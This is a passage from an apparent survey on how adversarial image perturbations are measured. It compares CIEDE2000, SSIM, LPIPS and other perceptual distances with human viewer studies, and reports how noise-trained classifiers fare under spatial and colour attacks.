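The CIE intended CIELAB for dyes and paints, and CIELUV for mixtures of coloured light, as in television. According to *Development of colour-difference formulae* (Luo, 2002), neither space agreed well with the experimental data of the time, but both did at least as well as the alternatives.

### CIEDE2000

CIELAB exaggerates differences between vivid colours. CIEDE2000, which the CIE published in 2001, starts from the CIELAB coordinates and corrects for this. It splits a difference into lightness ($L$), chroma ($C$, the distance from grey) and hue ($H$), and divides each part by its own weight:

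$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T \, \frac{\Delta C'}{S_C} \, \frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

The formula makes five corrections:

- $S_L$ is 1 at medium lightness and rises to about 1.75 at black and white, so lightness differences count for less at the extremes.
- $S_C$ grows with chroma. At a chroma of 80, it divides chroma differences by 4.6.
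- $S_H$ does the same for hue differences, but less strongly and by an amount that depends on the hue.
- Near grey, the formula stretches the green–red axis by up to half, so small tints there count for more.
- $R_T$ links chroma and hue for blues, around a hue angle of 275 degrees, and is close to zero elsewhere.

CIEDE2000's corrections to CIELAB distance can reverse which of two colour pairs counts as more different, as test colours in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula* (Sharma, Wu and Dalal, 2005) show. A pinkish grey and a greenish grey are 5.0 apart in CIELAB and 7.2 apart by CIEDE2000. Two saturated blues are 9.2 apart in CIELAB but only 3.4 by CIEDE2000.

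*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for reading the values. A difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close inspection, one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance, and one above 10 means the colours are different.

CIEDE2000 is meant only for small colour differences. It also contains jumps, because the mean hue of two colours on opposite sides of grey can swing by 180 degrees after a tiny change in one of them. In one of the 2005 test pairs, changing a coordinate from 0.0010 to 0.0011 raises the distance from 7.18 to 7.22. Sharma, Wu and colleagues (2004), in *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations*, found that the largest jump is 0.274 for colours less than 5 CIELAB units apart, and that jumps grow sharply beyond that. The jumps should matter little for faint changes. But a hue shift that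 turns a red car green is far outside the range for which the CIE recommends the formula, so CIEDE2000 is a doubtful way to rank such attacks.

### Large noise that is hard to see

*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) uses CIEDE2000 to decide where to put noise. Its opening example is a plain green patch with RGB values (15, 240, 15). Random noise of up to 15 levels is visible in the green channel, but the same noise is invisible in the blue channel. Lowering the green value by 15 and lowering the blue value by 15 are changes of the same size under an $l_p$ norm, but with the usual conversion from RGB, the first changes the colour by about 3.4 CIEDE2000 units and the second by about 0.3.

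Zhao and colleagues compute $\Delta E_{00}$ at every pixel and take the $l_2$ norm of the results as the colour distance between two images. Their attack PerC-C&W puts this distance into the Carlini and Wagner attack in place of the usual $l_2$ norm, and minimises

$$\left\| \Delta E_{00}(x, x') \right\|_2 + \lambda f(x'),$$

where $f$ is a margin loss that falls as the altered image $x'$ comes closer to fooling the classifier. The attack has to search for a good $\lambda$ for each image, which is slow.

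A faster version, PerC-AL, does not use $\lambda$. While the classifier still labels the image correctly, PerC-AL takes steps that make an error more likely. Once the label is wrong, PerC-AL takes steps that reduce the colour distance until the label is correct again. It alternates between the two many times and returns the misclassified image with the smallest colour distance.

Zhao and colleagues compared both attacks with three noise attacks on 1,000 photographs, with Inception-v3 as the classifier. I-FGSM repeats small FGSM steps under an $l_\infty$ limit, which it raises until the attack works. C&W (the Carlini and Wagner attack) and DDN search for the change with the smallest $l_2$ norm. Every attack reached its target class on every image. The table shows the average size of each attack's changes at its largest computing budget.

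| Attack | $l_2$ norm in RGB | Largest change (of 255 levels) | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.6 | 318 |
| C&W | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 |

The $l_\infty$ norm and the colour distance rank the five attacks in almost opposite orders. I-FGSM has the smallest maximum change to any value but by far the largest colour distance, because it slightly alters nearly every pixel. PerC-AL changes some values by about twice the usual limit of 8/255, yet has the smallest colour distance. These photographs are 299 × 299 pixels, so dividing the colour distance by 299 gives the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel, which is about 0.2 for PerC-AL and 1.1 for I-FGSM.

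The PerC attacks minimise colour distance, so their low colour distances show only that the optimisation worked. Zhao and colleagues support the claim that people notice the changes less with example images, not a viewer study. The advantage they describe is clearest when the attack must fool the classifier by a wide margin. At their highest setting, PerC-AL's colour distance was 115, compared with 238 for DDN. Both kinds of noise are hard to hide in smooth areas of weak colour, such as a pale wall. CIEDE2000 assigns relatively large distances to small tints near grey, so few large changes there would be invisible.

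Later attacks use several measures, including CIEDE2000. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses plain CIELAB distance because CIEDE2000 is not an $l_p$ distance in any colour space and takes more computation to optimise. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* describes an attack that can minimise CIEDE2000, LPIPS or either of two $l_p$ norms.

Colour distance shares an important limitation with $l_p$ norms because both compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way would leave the score unchanged, although a change that was hidden in foliage might now stand out. Zhao and colleagues partly address this with a variant of PerC-AL that gives colour differences less weight where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot.

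### SSIM: brightness, contrast and structure

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a window $x$ and its counterpart $y$, let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the mean pixel values, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. SSIM multiplies three terms, for luminance, contrast and structure:

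$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_3}.$$

The constants keep the fractions stable when the other quantities are near zero. For values from 0 to 255, the usual choices are $C_1 = 6.5$, $C_2 = 58.5$ and $C_3 = 29.3$. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

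Suppose that an edit brightens every pixel of a patch by 25 levels, which takes its mean from 100 to 125. The luminance term becomes

$$\frac{2 \times 100 \times 125}{100^2 + 125^2} \approx 0.976,$$

and the constant $C_1$ hardly changes this. The pixels vary around their mean exactly as before, so the contrast and structure terms stay at 1 and the patch scores 0.976. An $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255 would forbid this change three times over. SSIM is less lenient in the dark, because the luminance term depends mostly on the ratio of the means. The same 25 levels added to a patch with a mean of 10 give a score of about 0.53.

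If a patch has vertical stripes one pixel wide, with values of 75 and 125, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes. The mean and standard deviation don't change, so the luminance and contrast terms are 1. But every pixel that was above the mean is now below it, so the covariance changes sign and the structure term falls to about −0.91, close to the lowest possible score of −1. A viewer would see the same stripes. The SSIM score therefore falls far more for a tiny movement of fine texture than for an obvious change of brightness. For broad shapes, the same one-pixel movement affects only the windows that contain an edge.

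SSIM also depends on where noise falls. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 lowers the score of a completely flat patch to about 0.70, but it lowers the score of a patch whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 40 to only about 0.99. This matches the common experience that grain is visible in a clear sky but hard to see in grass.

Many programs compute SSIM on brightness alone. An attack such as chroma-shift, which leaves the brightness channel unchanged, would therefore get an almost perfect score however strange the colours became.

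### LPIPS: comparing a network's activations

LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, passes both images through an image-classification network and compares the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its answer. A layer of such a network produces a grid of positions with many channels at each position, and each channel responds to some local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps:

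1. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its $l_2$ norm, so that the list has length 1. Call the result for layer $l$ $\hat{g}_l(x)$.
2. Divide each layer's values by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the width and height of its grid, and join all the layers into one long vector:

$$\phi(x) = \left( \frac{\hat{g}_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat{g}_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}} \right).$$

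3. Take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, $d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$.

A layer with one position and two channels shows the effect of the first step. If the activations are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, both lists have length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$. If the activations are (3, 4) and (6, 8), both become (0.6, 0.8) and the distance is 0. LPIPS therefore depends on the mix of patterns at a position, and does not change when all of them strengthen or weaken by the same factor.

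The second step turns the sum over a layer's grid into an average, so that early layers, which have the largest grids, don't dominate. In an 8 × 8 layer, a difference of 0.28 at a single position adds $0.28/8 = 0.035$ if nothing else changes, while the same difference at all 64 positions adds 0.28. A strong alteration to a small area can therefore produce a low LPIPS distance.

LPIPS still compares activations at matching positions, so moving an object a long way increases the measured difference between the images. Small movements should matter less than they do in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, because deeper layers have coarser grids and each of their values summarises a larger area.

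Richard Zhang and colleagues also fitted a weight for each channel to people's judgements of which images look more alike. Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights, which avoids the need for human data, and rely on the original finding that LPIPS works well without them. The original formula also sums squared differences without taking a square root, so 0.28 in the example would become 0.08 even with equal weights. LPIPS values also depend on the network, since AlexNet and a ResNet have different activations. Values from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same network and the same version of the formula.

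### Measuring the movement itself

For a bent or rotated image, a researcher can measure how the pixels moved instead of comparing the resulting picture with the original. The two usual measures are the maximum displacement, which ADef caps at 3 pixels, and the total variation of the flow field, which sums the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels. Xiao and colleagues use total variation as the smoothness penalty in stAdv.

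Pixel displacement and total variation both depend on image size. A 30-degree rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 12 pixels and the corner of a 299-pixel photograph by about 109. The total variation is about 90 times as large for the photograph because it has about 90 times as many pairs of neighbouring pixels. Dividing displacement by image width, and total variation by the number of pairs, removes this effect.

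Rescaling cannot make a limit on displacement comparable with a limit on colour change. Displacement is measured in pixels rather than units of colour, and its visible effect depends on how sharp the nearby edges are. A cap of one pixel on movement and a cap of 0.06 on colour are therefore separate choices, and comparing the two numbers does not show which cap is stricter.

The measure also needs the flow field that the attacker used. This field can't be recovered from the two images alone, because many different fields give the same result in an evenly coloured area.

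Duhme and colleagues measure the structure of the pixel difference $\delta$ between the two images, which can be computed for any attack. One of their three smoothness measures blurs $\delta$ by increasing amounts and records how much it changes, with smaller changes giving a higher smoothness score. Under this definition, halving $\delta$ also halves these changes, so a fainter version of the same noise counts as smoother. One of their two sparsity measures is the Hoyer measure, which is 0 if all values have changed by the same amount and 1 if only one value has changed. In their tests of noise attacks on several networks and datasets, $l_p$ norms with $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance of smoothness and sparsity.

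A smooth deformation can produce an abrupt $\delta$. A gentle bend moves neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, but it changes pixel values mainly along edges, so $\delta$ consists of thin, abrupt lines. A uniform tint produces a perfectly smooth $\delta$, even when the tint is obvious.

### Newer learned measures

LPIPS compares two images position by position, which suits faint or local changes. DreamSim, which Fu, Tamir and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares whole images. It joins the output vectors of several large vision models, including CLIP and DINO, and uses the angle between the two images' joined vectors as the distance. Its designers fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 sets of three generated pictures, for which people had judged which of two pictures looked more like the third. The pictures differed in pose, layout and the number of objects, among other things. DreamSim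 should therefore respond strongly to edits that change what a picture shows or how it is arranged. It is less clearly suited to judging whether people could detect faint noise.

DISTS, a measure from 2020, applies ideas from SSIM to a network's activations. For each channel, it compares the two images' average activations over the whole image and measures how well their activations correlate position by position. The averages hardly change if fine texture moves by a pixel, so DISTS can tolerate the shifted stripes that SSIM scores badly.

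Researchers are also fitting new measures of colour difference. Kadyrgali, Muratbekova and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments*, describe CIEDE2000 as still the most widely accepted formula, but object that it is fixed and does not account for context. They asked seven people to rate each of 2,000 pairs of colours for similarity on a four-point scale, and trained regression models to predict the ratings. A linear model that used only differences in red, green and blue explained 48% of the variation in the ratings. One that used graded colour categories, which record how strongly a colour belongs to each of several named groups, explained 60%. The best model combined several descriptions of each colour and explained 70%. The pairs include very large differences, for which CIEDE2000 was never intended. However, they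 are plain patches, so the model has the same difficulty with textured photographs.

Recent attack papers often report many measures together. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nine in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* because they consider no single one adequate. Six of the nine compare the altered image with the original: LPIPS, DISTS, a multi-scale version of SSIM, a learned quality score called TOPIQ-FR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (the $l_2$ distance on a logarithmic scale) and LF, from an earlier wavelet-based attack. These six are suited to judging whether a change is imperceptible.

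Another two, NIQE and CLIP-IQA, rate the altered image alone. NIQE checks whether the image's pixel statistics resemble those of undistorted photographs, and CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to test whether a description such as "good photo" fits the image better than "bad photo". They come closer to measuring whether a change is plausible, though neither checks whether objects have their usual colours, such as green for grass. The last measure, FID, compares the activations of a whole set of altered images with those of a set of originals, so it can't be used to judge a single image.

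The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement appears. Dai and colleagues modified a standard noise attack to make its changes less visible. On the same images, this lowered LPIPS by 31% and NIQE by 21%, but raised multi-scale SSIM by only 3%.

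## What human viewers notice, and how well the measures predict it

A distance between images can stand in for human judgement only if it rises when people see a bigger difference, and checking this requires experiments with viewers. Researchers have asked viewers which of two images looks more realistic, whether two images are the same, at what strength a change becomes visible, and what an image shows. An altered image can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that viewers could not tell the difference means little unless we know what they were asked.

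### Which image looks more realistic?

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv's warped photographs on 93 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each trial showed an original and its altered version side by side for 2 seconds, then gave the viewer unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Across 600 altered images and 2,740 judgements, viewers chose the altered version 47.01% of the time (±1.96 points), compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

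Xiao and colleagues call the images "almost indistinguishable from natural images", which is fair as a summary, but the small gap is probably real. If everyone had guessed, 2,740 independent judgements would usually land within 2 points of 50%, and this result is 3 points away. (The judgements are not fully independent, because one person could judge up to 50 pairs, so the true margin is somewhat wider.)

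Asking viewers which of two pictures is the original tests whether the altered one looks realistic, not whether they can see a difference. If a lamp post leans slightly left in one picture and slightly right in the other, a viewer may notice at once and still not know which is the original. A score near 50% is therefore good evidence that the altered images are plausible, but weaker evidence that the changes are imperceptible.

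The bending was also very mild. The photographs appear to come from the experiment in which Xiao and colleagues searched for the smallest deformation that fooled an undefended Inception-v3. A more resistant classifier would force the attacker to bend the image further, and viewers might then do better than 47%.

In their study of colour attacks, Zhao and colleagues asked people which altered version of an image they would rather share. The answers are even weaker evidence of how visible the changes were, because people can prefer a version with an obvious change.

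### Same or different?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested visibility directly by showing viewers one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second, and asking whether the two were the same. The blank matters for spatial attacks because, without it, a shift of one pixel would probably look like a sudden jump.

The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each: $l_\infty$ noise, $l_2$ noise, stAdv, ReColorAdv, an attack that changes the coefficients JPEG files use to store an image, and PPGD and LPA, which search for errors within a limit on LPIPS distance. Viewers gave about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of ImageNet-100 photographs, or about five per pair. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different, a baseline for false alarms.

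The table shows the percentage of pairs that viewers called different, with the attack's limit in brackets. The $l_2$ limits here are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ noise | 7 (2/255) | 11 (4/255) | 39 (8/255) |
| $l_2$ noise | 8 (2.4) | 12 (4.7) | 51 (9.4) |
| JPEG | 6 (0.0625) | 16 (0.125) | 51 (0.25) |
| stAdv | 8 (0.025) | 17 (0.05) | 37 (0.1) |
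| ReColorAdv | 14 (0.03) | 42 (0.06) | 75 (0.12) |
| PPGD | 7 (0.25) | 9 (0.5) | 25 (1) |
| LPA | 14 (0.25) | 27 (0.5) | 45 (1) |

Viewers noticed noise at the usual limit of 8/255 in 39% of pairs of photographs. They noticed ReColorAdv at 0.06, the setting Laidlaw and Feizi originally used in CIELUV, in 42% of pairs, although the attack was meant to be invisible.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe limits with the same label as similarly perceptible. That is roughly true of the small limits, but at the medium ones ReColorAdv is far more visible than the other six attacks, whose visibility ranges from 9% to 27%. Their comparison of defences on ImageNet-100 uses the medium limits, so it allows ReColorAdv to make more noticeable changes than the other attacks. ReColorAdv's small limit would be a closer match to the others' medium limits. At its small limit, it fooled a classifier trained against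 it on 14.8% of images, compared with 30.8% at the medium limit.

Among the first five attacks in the table, $l_2$ noise had the highest success rate relative to its visibility. At the medium limit, it succeeded on 59.0% of images, while viewers noticed 12% of the changes. stAdv succeeded on 34.7%, and viewers noticed 17%. But each attack faced a classifier trained against that same attack, so a low success rate may mean only that the training worked well.

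### Raising a change until it shows

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), each viewer started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, and stopped when it became just noticeable. Viewers could go back to see the original again. Of 68 people, 42 passed all the attention checks.

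If an $l_p$ norm matched human vision, all just-noticeable versions of a picture would lie at the same distance from it. Sen and colleagues found a way to test this for every $p$ above zero at once. Their changes move $s$ chosen values by the same amount $a$, always towards the middle of the scale, so the norm of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a \, s^{1/p}.$$

Two changes with the same $s$ should therefore become visible at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. But when Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat picture, the median viewer noticed the changes at 62 levels if they were scattered and at 37 levels if they were around the eyes.

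On the panda picture, viewers also noticed a change to a central square of 101 × 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels, compared with 9.5 for a change to the whole picture. For a given $a$, altering the whole picture gives a larger norm for every finite $p$ and the same norm for $p = \infty$, so no $l_p$ norm can explain why the change to the square was easier to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

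SSIM failed the same kind of test, and so did the distance between the two images' vectors in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3. For the just-noticeable versions of the macaw image, the median network distance was 1.8 with scattered red dots and 13.6 with PGD noise. This gap would be expected, because Sen and colleagues crafted the PGD noise against Inception-v3 itself, and noise designed to disrupt a network moves that network's activations much further than its visibility would suggest. The result does not show that LPIPS would fail too, because LPIPS compares several layers instead of only the last, and a researcher can compute it with a network that is not under attack.

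They also rejected earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance. Their version compares histograms of pixel values and ignores where the pixels are, so rejecting it does not test the distance that Wong and colleagues used to limit movement.

Of the measures in the study, the $l_3$ norm came closest to being constant at the point where changes became visible. This ranking is less secure than the rejections. To compare measures on different scales, Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the picture's distance from a black image and looked for the smallest standard deviation. By that test, a measure on which just-noticeable changes score 0.001, give or take 0.001, would beat one on which they score 0.1, give or take 0.01, although the second is far more consistent relative to its average. The study also used only three photographs, and none of the changes moved pixels.

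### What does the picture show?

Sharif and colleagues used the loosest standard, whether people still give the image its original label. Separate groups labelled unaltered images, ordinary adversarial images, and images designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. The two kinds of adversarial image were at comparable distances from the originals.

On CIFAR-10, with an $l_2$ limit of 6, people correctly labelled 93% of the unaltered images, 89% of the ordinary adversarial ones and 57% of the misleading ones. With an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. The first limit is six times the $l_2$ limit that Laidlaw and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and the second is about three times 8/255, so these results don't show whether tighter limits also allow images that people mislabel.

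Sharif and colleagues raised SSIM for the ordinary adversarial images and lowered it for the misleading ones, while keeping the $l_p$ distance the same. SSIM therefore separated images that people could name from images that they often could not, which the $l_p$ distance could not do.

But SSIM fails in some cases too. A picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy scored only 0.36. Two portraits with different people's faces scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for one of the portraits and a copy of it with random noise added. A limit on SSIM would therefore rule out the rotated horse but still allow the changed face.

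### What a correlation of 0.94 means

The strongest evidence for LPIPS comes from the same-or-different study. Laidlaw and colleagues computed the average LPIPS distance for each attack at each strength and compared it with the percentage of pairs that viewers called different. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS based on AlexNet and slightly lower with a ResNet-50. Even a network with random weights predicted visibility better than the $l_2$ distance, so part of the benefit comes from the structure of convolutional networks rather than from training.

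The correlation is over averages, about 21 of them, and each average covers some 130 pairs of images. Averaging hides the differences between individual images. To see how much it can hide, suppose that LPIPS and visibility both contain a shared part that depends only on the attack and its strength, with a variance of 1, plus separate random variation for each image, with a variance of 9. For single images, the correlation is then

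$$\frac{1}{1 + 9} = 0.1,$$

so LPIPS would say almost nothing about whether people can see a particular change. After averaging over 133 images, the random part shrinks to $9/133$, and the correlation becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9/133} \approx 0.94.$$

These variances are invented, and the real correlation for single images is very probably higher than 0.1, but we can't determine it from the reported figure. That figure supports using LPIPS to compare the typical visibility of whole attacks, whereas an attacker's limit applies to each image separately.

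Part of the correlation also comes from comparing small, medium and large versions of the same attack, since almost any distance rises when an attack gets stronger. The table also shows that an LPIPS limit alone is a poor guide to how visible an attack will be. PPGD and LPA had the same limits, computed with the same AlexNet, but at a limit of 0.5 viewers noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. PPGD may not have used its full allowance, which would explain part of the gap.

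### Distances across kinds of change

Laidlaw and colleagues also measured the distance between original ImageNet-100 images and versions altered by noise, JPEG, stAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. The $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ distances varied widely between attacks, while the LPIPS distances were similar. This similarity is the main argument for LPIPS for a defender who wants a single limit that covers all of these attacks.

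The alternative, a very large $l_p$ limit, fails because it also admits images that people often mislabel. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted, and both were at least 15.8 from the originals in $l_2$ distance. An $l_2$ ball wide enough to include them would also include the images at a distance of 6 that people labelled correctly only 57% of the time.

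LPIPS may have a similar problem with rotation. It compares activations at matching positions, so a large rotation could well produce a distance far above a limit that suits stAdv. None of the attacks in the comparison rotated or shifted the whole image.

### Mixing noise and bending

Bending an image as well as adding noise lets an attacker do more damage, but it might also make the changes more visible. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) used LPIPS and SSIM to check this in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*. They attacked a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 that they had trained against the combined attack.

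| Noise limit (of 255) | Displacement limit (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1 | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3 | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8 | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a displacement of up to 0.4 pixels to the noise lowered accuracy by 13 points and slightly reduced both distances, even though the attack could now change the image in more ways. One likely reason is that the attack's loss stops driving further changes once the image is misclassified, and combining noise with displacement may reach that point with less of each.

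In a second experiment, Jordan and colleagues dropped the fixed limits and searched for the misclassified image with the lowest LPIPS distance, this time against a noise-trained network. Allowing bending as well as noise lowered the average LPIPS distance by about a third. The SSIM distance fell by a similar proportion, although the attack was not designed to reduce it, so the attack is less likely to have merely exploited a quirk of LPIPS. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the combined attacks are harder to see. The fall in both distances on CIFAR-10 is reasonable but not conclusive evidence for this, as they did not show the images to any viewers.

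### Attacks on the measures themselves

A measure that predicts human judgement on ordinary images may stop predicting it once an attacker optimises against the measure. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested this using a reference image and two altered versions of it. A measure ranks the two versions by their distance from the reference. The attacker then tries to reverse the ranking by adding a change to one version that is too faint to notice.

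Three attacks reversed the ranking by AlexNet-based LPIPS in 64%, 78% and 82% of cases. The 82% was for a one-pixel attack, which reversed SSIM's ranking in only 18% of cases. VGG-based LPIPS was no more robust overall, with the same attacks reversing its ranking in 77%, 88% and 66% of cases. So the version of LPIPS that agreed best with viewers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues is also easy to attack.

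Counting a reversed ranking as a successful attack is fairly lenient, because when two images are almost equally far from the reference, a small change in distance is enough to reverse their order. This criterion also detects only cases where the distance changes although the picture looks the same, and misses visible changes that barely affect the distance.

A network that computes a distance can be hardened in the same ways as a classifier. A designer can train it on images crafted to mislead it, or build it so that its output vector $\phi$ never moves further than its input does in $l_2$ distance. The second method gives a guarantee. If $d(x, y) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|_2$, then adding noise $\delta$ to $y$ changes the distance by at most the size of the noise:

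$$|d(x, y + \delta) - d(x, y)| \le \|\delta\|_2.$$

This guarantee protects the measure against faint noise, but it does little for a slightly rotated image, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is large and the guarantee therefore allows a large change in distance. It also doesn't prevent the measure from missing changes that people notice, since a measure that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the inequality.

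### What a limit on an attacker requires

According to Sharif and colleagues, a small distance between two images would ideally be both necessary and sufficient for them to look alike. If images can look alike without being close, a classifier can pass every test and still be open to invisible attacks. Adversarial training may also teach the classifier to label some pictures differently from people if images that are close can look different.

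Both conditions have to hold for each image, and an average over many images can't establish that. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold may differ from one image to another. The scale also has to stay fixed, but LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet tend to be about twice those computed with a ResNet-50. If the activations come from the classifier under attack, the threat model differs for each classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their main tests by always using AlexNet.

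The hardest requirement is that the conditions still hold after a deliberate search for exceptions. Laidlaw and colleagues mention one such procedure, the MAD competition, which uses constrained optimisation to evaluate perceptual measures. One can fix a distance, search for the images at that distance that should look most and least like the original, and show them to viewers. Sharif and colleagues did roughly this when they fixed the $l_2$ distance and raised or lowered SSIM.

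LPA is a similar but partial test of LPIPS, because it searches everywhere inside the limit but looks for images that fool a classifier, not for the most visible change the limit allows. Viewers noticed 45% of its changes at an LPIPS limit of 1, and an attacker who did not care about being seen could probably make more obvious changes within the same limit.

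## How noise-trained models perform under spatial and colour attacks

Noise-trained classifiers lose most of their accuracy when an attacker bends, rotates or shifts the image, and less when the attacker only changes its colours. The main measurements date from 2017 to 2020 and cover convolutional networks, so they don't show how noise-trained vision transformers or adversarially trained versions of CLIP would perform. Each experiment also tested an undefended network for comparison.

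### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues ran their rotation and shift attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained against $l_\infty$ noise. The table compares these networks' accuracy, in per cent, with that of standard networks.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 80.2 |
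| One random setting | 94.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 81.2 | 62.7 | 33.2 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3 | 51.2 | 20.1 | 19.4 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8 | 34.1 | 66.2 | 59.0 |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0 | 72.0 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Grid, both together | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

On CIFAR-10, noise training raises accuracy under the full grid from 2.8% to only 6.0%. The noise-trained network does slightly worse than the standard one under shifts alone and under rotations alone, but it also labels fewer unaltered images correctly. Noise training makes almost no difference to either attack when we count only the images each network labels correctly before the attack. Of those, the noise-trained network still labels 74% correctly under the worst shift and 26% under the worst rotation, compared with 71% and 27% for the standard one.

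Noise training makes networks less robust to spatial attacks on MNIST. Accuracy under the full grid of rotations and shifts falls from 26.0% for the standard network to 1.2% for the noise-trained one. The drop comes from shifts. When digits move by at most 3 pixels in each direction, the standard network is 89.8% accurate and the noise-trained one 34.1%, while their accuracy under rotation is nearly the same. Even when the spatial change is picked at random instead of searched for, the noise-trained network makes twice as many errors (12% against 6%). MNIST is also the dataset on which adversarial training had worked best against noise, so a high score against noise there is not evidence of robustness to shifts.

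Gradient search alone would not have revealed this on MNIST. Under 200 gradient steps, the noise-trained network looks slightly better than the standard one, at 81.2% against 79.8%. On CIFAR-10, gradient search does much more damage to the noise-trained network than to the standard one, although the two are about equally fragile under grid search. One possible reason is that noise training leaves a smoother loss surface, which gradient search can climb further before getting stuck.

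### The first stAdv tests

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on three small MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks after PGD training, with noise limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Network | stAdv, undefended | stAdv, PGD-trained | Carlini and Wagner, PGD-trained | FGSM, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.95 | 48.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
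| MNIST, model B | 99.98 | 49.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| MNIST, model C | 100 | 28.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 99.56 | 49.2 | 21.4 | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 98.84 | 31.6 | 13.9 | 14.9 |

PGD training cut the success of stAdv by half or more, but it cut the success of the noise attacks much further. On MNIST, stAdv succeeded at least 16 times as often as the Carlini and Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was only about 2.3, because the noise attacks did better there. (Xiao and colleagues write that the defences held both noise attacks below 10%, which is true of their MNIST figures but not of all their CIFAR-10 ones.)

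Training on FGSM noise gave similar results, as did ensemble adversarial training, which adds noise crafted against other networks. stAdv succeeded on 29% to 50% of images against networks trained in these two ways.

Read alone, these figures suggest that noise training gives a fair amount of protection against bending. Later tests found much less.

### Stronger bending, and a first look at colour

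In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi measured 16.0% accuracy under stAdv for a noise-trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.9% for the undefended version. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues found even lower accuracy with a 50-layer ResNet. They limited noise to 8/255 for $l_\infty$ and 1 for $l_2$, and kept the original limits for stAdv and ReColorAdv. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | $l_\infty$ noise | $l_2$ noise | stAdv | ReColorAdv |
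|---|---|---|---|---|---|
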